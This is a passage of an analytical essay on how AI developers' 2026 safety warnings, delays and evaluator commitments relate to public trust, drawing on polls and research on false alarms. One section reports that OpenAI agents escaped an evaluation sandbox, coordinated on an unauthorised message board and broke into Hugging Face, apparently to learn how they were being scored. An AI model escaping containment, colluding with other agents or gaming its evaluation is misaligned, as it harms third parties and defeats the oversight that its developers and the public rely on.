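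Amodei said he had not supported earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He argued that researchers could learn from current models how AI goes wrong, so an extra year or two would be useful. He did not want to halt training. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

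The essay's warning was weak evidence of danger because Anthropic risked little by making it. The essay asked everyone to slow down together, so Anthropic would lose nothing if the others refused. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors six weeks later that it would not slow down alone. Karpf observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". A reader who assumes a 60 percent chance that Amodei would have written such an essay without any new danger should raise their estimate of that danger's probability only from 20 to 27 percent.

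The promise to admit evaluators is worth more, because people with inside access can contradict the company. How much more depends on their independence, which Karpf doubts. Amodei's model is the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf argues that those work because the government requires them and can punish the bank. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees around them earn, he expects many to eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. Amodei had already asked governments to make the arrangement compulsory for other companies, which would meet part of this objection. But Anthropic's control over evaluators is a practical concern, because in the autumn the company redacted much of METR's best evidence and dropped a check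 on its use of computing power.

On November 30, Amodei announced two delays to Anthropic's model development. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and this wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) put this delay in the headline of *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic's 14.

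If a developer normally puts a new model to work on its successor every 90 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen each round to 104 days and slow the cycle by about 13 percent. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 40 to 50 percent. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because older models can keep working during the wait. Anthropic has accepted a small part of the delay that it wants the law to impose on everyone. This counts against Karpf's claim that Amodei asks the government to require only what Anthropic already does, but it also confirms that Anthropic will not accept the full delay alone.

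Investors did not treat even the small sacrifice as a loss. Parekh reports that the shares, which had fallen below $83 the week before, rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, adding roughly $130 billion to the company's market value. The rise may have had other causes, but a speed limit on self-improvement also implies that a company's models are good enough to need one, so a step that delays research can still work as an advertisement. The training delay is the better signal, because Anthropic would have given its rivals six weeks for nothing if the danger were imaginary. Outsiders would still need evidence that the company had been ready to start in November.

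### How a claim can be self-serving and true

In the numerical example, even the warning from the company with a strong motive to exaggerate raised the reader's belief in the danger from 20 to 27 percent. A known motive is a reason to give a warning less weight, but the warning is evidence against the danger only if the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. Critics who conclude that a warning is false because it helps the company sell shares overlook this condition.

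Neither a commercial motive nor sincerity shows whether a developer's claim is true. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to announce that Mythos Preview could find thousands of software flaws, but Mozilla then fixed 271 of them in one version of Firefox. Karpf and Ben Thompson both think that Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings, but the leaders' forecasts could still be wrong.

The table compares claims that all served the speaker's interests, at least in part.

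| Claim | What outsiders could check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview finds serious flaws (Anthropic) | Individual flaws, through software makers and security firms | Largely confirmed, with inflated severity ratings |
| AlphaEvolve multiplies certain matrices in 48 steps (Google DeepMind) | The method itself | Confirmed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex may be High in cybersecurity (OpenAI) | The named tests and their limits | The doubt was justified; the ability remained unproven |
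| AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of 2 (Anthropic) | Nothing, until METR saw the private report | Consistent with the central estimate, but uninformative |
| Meta's systems are improving themselves (Zuckerberg) | Nothing | Unknown |

The supported claims were specific enough that someone outside the company could have shown them to be false. Developers were also more credible when they published results that weakened their own case, as OpenAI did when it reported that its agents succeeded in only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Neither the size of a claim nor the speaker's tone reliably indicated whether it was supported. Anthropic's claim about Mythos was among the most dramatic in the industry and held up fairly well, whereas Zuckerberg's modest "slow for now" gave readers nothing to test.

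Amodei's botnet forecast falls between these groups. It has a deadline, because his 12 months end in September 2027, and it describes a recognisable event. But he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of the attack, so he would not be proved wrong if no attack happened by then. Anthropic could make the forecast testable by naming a simulated network that agents should be able to seize by that date and letting an outside evaluator run the test.

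## What the messages do to public trust

A developer's message can change what people think of AI, of the company, or of the danger it describes. Polls often don't separate these opinions. A nurse might rely on a chatbot every day, consider its maker greedy, and still believe the maker's warning that its next model could help somebody build a weapon. A question about "trust in AI" would not show whether the warning convinced the nurse.

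### Trust in the technology and in its makers

YouGov (2026) asked Americans in February how much they trusted AI itself. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) covers how confident Americans are that AI will act in the public interest.

Pollsters word their questions about companies in different ways. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) concerns trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, so the answers cover banks and shops as well as AI developers. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) gives Pew Research Center's figures on companies and government. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the leaders of AI companies. The question closest to safety announcements is in *National AI Toplines* (2025), for which the advocacy group Demand Progress asked likely voters whether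 they trusted AI developers "to adequately prioritize safety".

| Poll of Americans | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, February 2026 | AI | 35% trust it at least a fair amount, 58% not much or not at all |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | AI acting in the public interest | 46% confident |
| Gallup, 2026 | Businesses using AI responsibly | 27% have "a lot" of trust or "some" |
| Pew in The Next Web, February 2026, 5,119 adults | Companies' handling of AI | 59% distrust them |
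| Demand Progress, November 2025, 2,257 likely voters | AI developers giving safety enough priority | 12% trust them, 70% distrust them |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | 24% have a lot of trust or some, 74% little or none |

These percentages can't be ranked, because the pollsters offered different answer choices to different groups of people. Demand Progress, as an advocacy group, also has an interest in a striking result. But Pew, Quinnipiac and Demand Progress all found that most people distrusted the companies or their leaders. The government did no better in Pew's survey, where 67 percent distrusted it to regulate AI.

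Distrust has not stopped people from using the technology. About half of American adults use chatbots, and roughly one in four do so daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In a May survey of 1,501 adults, more than a quarter had used AI for medical information in the past week, and just as many had acted on an AI answer without checking it (Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026)). A company's user growth is therefore not evidence that the public believes its safety claims.

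People also hold mixed views of what the companies want. In May, CBS News (2026) asked Americans what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging the use of AI. Seventy-eight percent agreed that the companies wanted more power for themselves, and 71 percent agreed that they wanted scientific and medical advances, so many people must have agreed with both.

All of these polls are American, and attitudes elsewhere can be very different. Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust in many countries, reported in 2025 that 72 percent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States.

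### Whether people believe the warnings

Only one of these polls asked directly about the companies' warnings. Public First, a London polling firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico on September 13–15, 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The remaining quarter or so chose neither answer.

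The question was about sincerity, so people who think the leaders are sincere may still doubt their forecasts. In the same poll, 17 percent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". The poll supports a weaker conclusion, that many people share the leaders' fear, which may come from films, scientists or their own unease about the technology.

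In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53 percent already answered somewhat or very likely (SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026)). Comparing this with Politico's figures doesn't show a clear trend, because the result depends on which answers one counts. Belief rose by ten points in eleven months if a "moderate" risk is equivalent to "somewhat likely", but fell by 16 points if only "significant" and "almost certain" are equivalent.

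People can also believe that the leaders are sincere and still distrust them. About half of Public First's sample thought the warnings were sincere, and two weeks later 74 percent of Quinnipiac's sample had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both results describe the same public, the two groups add up to about 124 percent, so at least about 24 percent of Americans belong to both, and as many as half could.

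For its *Focus Poll* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults answering open questions about AI in March and early April. The largest group, 33 percent, were concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. A few people said that even those building AI don't seem to feel in control of it.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes why the companies struggle to talk about AI's power without sounding suspicious. If they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed AI up, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". Hypocrisy would mean that the leaders believe their warnings but ignore them, whereas they could use the warnings as marketing without believing them. Politico asked only about the second charge, so some people who called the leaders sincere may also think them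 hypocrites.

Nobody appears to have asked the public about a specific safety assurance, such as OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra is below its High threshold for self-improvement. The closest evidence is about the companies' conduct in general. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four Americans said that technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm. Respondents who held that view could still accept every test result in a system card.

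### Before and after April, June and September

If the announcements of 2026 changed public opinion, polls that asked the same question before and after them should show the change. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center provides the best such comparison in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which it interviewed 1,241 people in February and March and again between June 16 and July 19. Between the two rounds, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, published "When AI builds itself", and released and then withdrew Fable 5.

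| Annenberg's question | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% |
| Expects AI's effect on the US to be negative | 42% | 39% |
| Thinks the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| Opposes new data centres nearby | 49% | 61% |

Only the change in opinion on data centres is statistically significant, which shows that the survey could detect a real shift. There was no comparable shift in how people expected AI to affect the country, and people did not report hearing more about AI than before. Many of them may never have come across the announcements, which reached specialists, investors and officials first.

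Other polls taken before and after the spring had similar results. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited or more concerned. In late June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 50 percent a year earlier. Sampling error could easily produce that difference.

An earlier Quinnipiac release with the same main title, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 55 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. Quinnipiac published that result on March 30, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By the end of September, Quinnipiac's figure was 53 percent. Opinion on this question had therefore worsened before the year's most dramatic warnings and did not get worse after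 them. Gallup also found that trust fell between 2025 and 2026, from 31 to 27 percent among all adults and from 30 to 20 percent among those under 30, but its survey is annual, so the drop can't be tied to any one month.

Rutgers found overall confidence in AI at 46 percent in both late 2024 and August 2026, but the two parties moved in opposite directions. Confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. The companies' messages went to both groups, so these shifts probably have more to do with party politics than with the messages.

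There are signs of a stronger reaction in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll taken on September 18–21, and the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans as wanting to slow AI development but not stop it. The Associated Press's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that in October 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep it under human control. But Pew Research Center had already found in February that a majority thought AI was advancing too quickly.

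Even a clear jump in September would not show which message caused it. OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" on September 3, and the company announced its research intern on September 6. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, and Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12. Public First began its interviews the next day. People were also still hearing about the attack on Hugging Face, and midterm election campaigns had taken up the issue of data centres. Any of these could have changed people's answers about AI, and they may have strengthened one another.

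Comparing people who heard an announcement with people who didn't would not solve the problem, because it would largely compare AI users with non-users. In Annenberg's summer survey, 91 percent of heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53 percent of non-users. Heavy users were also more likely to expect AI to be good for the country, at 29 percent compared with 9 percent.

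The lack of a visible change is also inconclusive, because an announcement can have a considerable effect on the people it reaches and still barely move the national figure. If one adult in five hears about an announcement and one in ten of those changes their mind, the national figure moves by only two points, less than Annenberg's margin of error of about 3.5.

### What experiments on AI warnings found

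Experiments avoid these problems because researchers decide at random who reads which message. The largest experimental study on this subject is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. They tested a claim made by some AI ethicists that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already does, such as discrimination and misinformation. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various dangers.

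The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. These results are good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about individual readers. They don't rule out distraction among legislators or newspaper editors, who have limited time and space to give to AI.

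The result also applies only partly to companies' announcements. Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, not trust. Their participants read headlines once and answered soon afterwards, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years from companies that sell the technology they warn about.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings about extinction won't build the civil society movement that AI safety needs. Its main example is the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in 2023. The statement attracted more attention than any similar effort, but the paper finds little strong evidence that such attention has mobilised the public. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's findings, since people can become more worried without acting.

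No known published experiment has shown people the same capability warning attributed to a company, an independent scientist and a government agency. Polls show only who people want to do the safety testing. In September 2025, 72 percent of Americans told Gallup that independent experts should run safety tests on AI, according to a compilation by the advocacy group Public Citizen. A year later, Quinnipiac found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. People who want outside testing may still not believe the tester's findings, especially after a company has redacted much of the evidence.

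The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could pair each of the three speakers with a warning and with a reassurance, making six versions, and ask readers whether they believed the message and trusted the speaker. They would need about 1,570 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions. The total, roughly 9,400 people, is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

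### False alarms and speakers with something to lose

Critics often say that AI companies are crying wolf, and that people will ignore a real warning after enough false ones. Weather researchers have tested this idea for decades. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different rates of false tornado warnings, allowing for other differences such as the strength of the storm. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries. The likely explanation is that people in areas with more false alarms took shelter less often, though casualty records can't show people's reasoning.

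The effect was less simple in the laboratory. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a frost brought a large penalty. A computer program gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt when no frost came. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to poor decisions, and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

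The finding about probabilities is the most useful one for AI developers, because it supports publishing the probability that a danger is real whenever they activate safeguards as a precaution. Readers who have seen that figure have less reason to feel deceived if the danger turns out not to exist.

The rest of the research on weather warnings applies less well to AI. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants learned each morning whether there had been a frost. With AI, the public may never find out whether a warning was false, as the long dispute over GPT-2 shows. Weather services also tell people what to do when a tornado is coming, such as going down to the basement, and researchers can observe whether they do it. AI companies rarely ask the public to do anything in response to their warnings. They also sell the technology they warn about, so people may suspect a commercial motive, which they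 seldom do with weather services.

Research on speakers who argue against their own interest bears on that suspicion. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments about the courts' powers from a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded few people when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken later tested why in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). When a speaker takes a position that listeners don't expect given the speaker's background or audience, they tend to conclude that the facts compelled it.

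An AI company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be speaking against its own interest, but only to listeners who think the warning hurts the company. The 26 percent who told Public First that such warnings are marketing think they help the company, so they have no extra reason to believe them. Everyone can see that a company benefits from saying its model is safe. The research therefore implies that people should believe a company's warnings more readily than its reassurances. The polls are consistent with this, since about half of Americans thought the warnings sincere and only 12 percent of likely voters trusted developers on safety, but the two questions are too different to confirm it.

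### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 tested one of those reassurances. OpenAI was running AI agents through a cybersecurity evaluation in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

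In September, The Express Tribune reported in a headline that the agents had been probing Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the break-in. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

A single escape can disprove a company's claim that its agents are isolated, but almost nothing can disprove its warning that a model may be dangerous. The public will therefore see companies' reassurances proved wrong more often than their warnings, even if the companies are equally careless with both.

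The break-in should also have made OpenAI's promises of containment less credible and its warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks more credible. Someone who drew both conclusions might give a pollster the same answer about "trust in AI companies" as before. None of the survey questions above mentions OpenAI, so they can't separate the two effects. The steady confidence in AI that Rutgers found in August therefore doesn't show that the attack left OpenAI's reputation unharmed.

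### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early stage of model training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", as Landymore reports. Coxon no longer had a product to sell, so his statement is further evidence that the warnings are not only advertising, but it does not support the companies' reassurances.

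Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon left, though he may not have meant it as a response.

By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI too, calling its culture "broken". Robinson had led the writing of the company's safety reports, so his departure bears more directly on what the public can believe. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). A broken culture is a reason to read the company's safety reports more sceptically, but Robinson's remark doesn't identify a false statement in any of them. OpenAI's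 reply is equally general, and outsiders can't check it without knowing which work the company slowed and when.

A resignation is a costly signal if the employee gives up pay or shares, and in that respect former staff resemble the speakers in Eagly's experiments. Former staff also know things that outsiders don't. But employees who leave in protest are not a random sample of informed staff, and those who stay because they think the company is careful seldom make headlines.

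### Measured and inferred links

A safety announcement changes public trust only if people hear it, understand it, form a view of the speaker and then revise their opinion of the company. Researchers have measured only some of these steps.

| Link | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People hear the announcement | Annenberg's question on how much people have heard about AI | Measured for AI in general, not for any one announcement |
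| They notice how cautious the wording is | None | Not measured |
| They think the speaker is sincere | Public First's poll for Politico | Measured once, for warnings of extinction |
| The warning makes them more worried | Hoes and Gilardi's experiments | Measured, for news headlines |
| It changes their trust in the company | Polls taken before and after announcements | Inferred |
| A false alarm weakens the next warning | Studies of tornado and frost warnings | Measured for weather, inferred for AI |

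The charge that hype has exhausted the public's trust and the companies' hope that candour about danger will earn it both depend on the last two links. Americans already distrusted AI companies by a wide margin before the April 2026 announcements, which left limited room for further damage, and nobody has shown that a frank warning won any of them over.

The lack of evidence on how people interpret the wording matters most when developers activate safeguards as a precaution, because some journalists have reported these decisions as confirmed findings. No pollster is known to have shown a random sample of adults OpenAI's original sentence about GPT-5.3-Codex and asked them what the company had claimed, though this would be easy to do.
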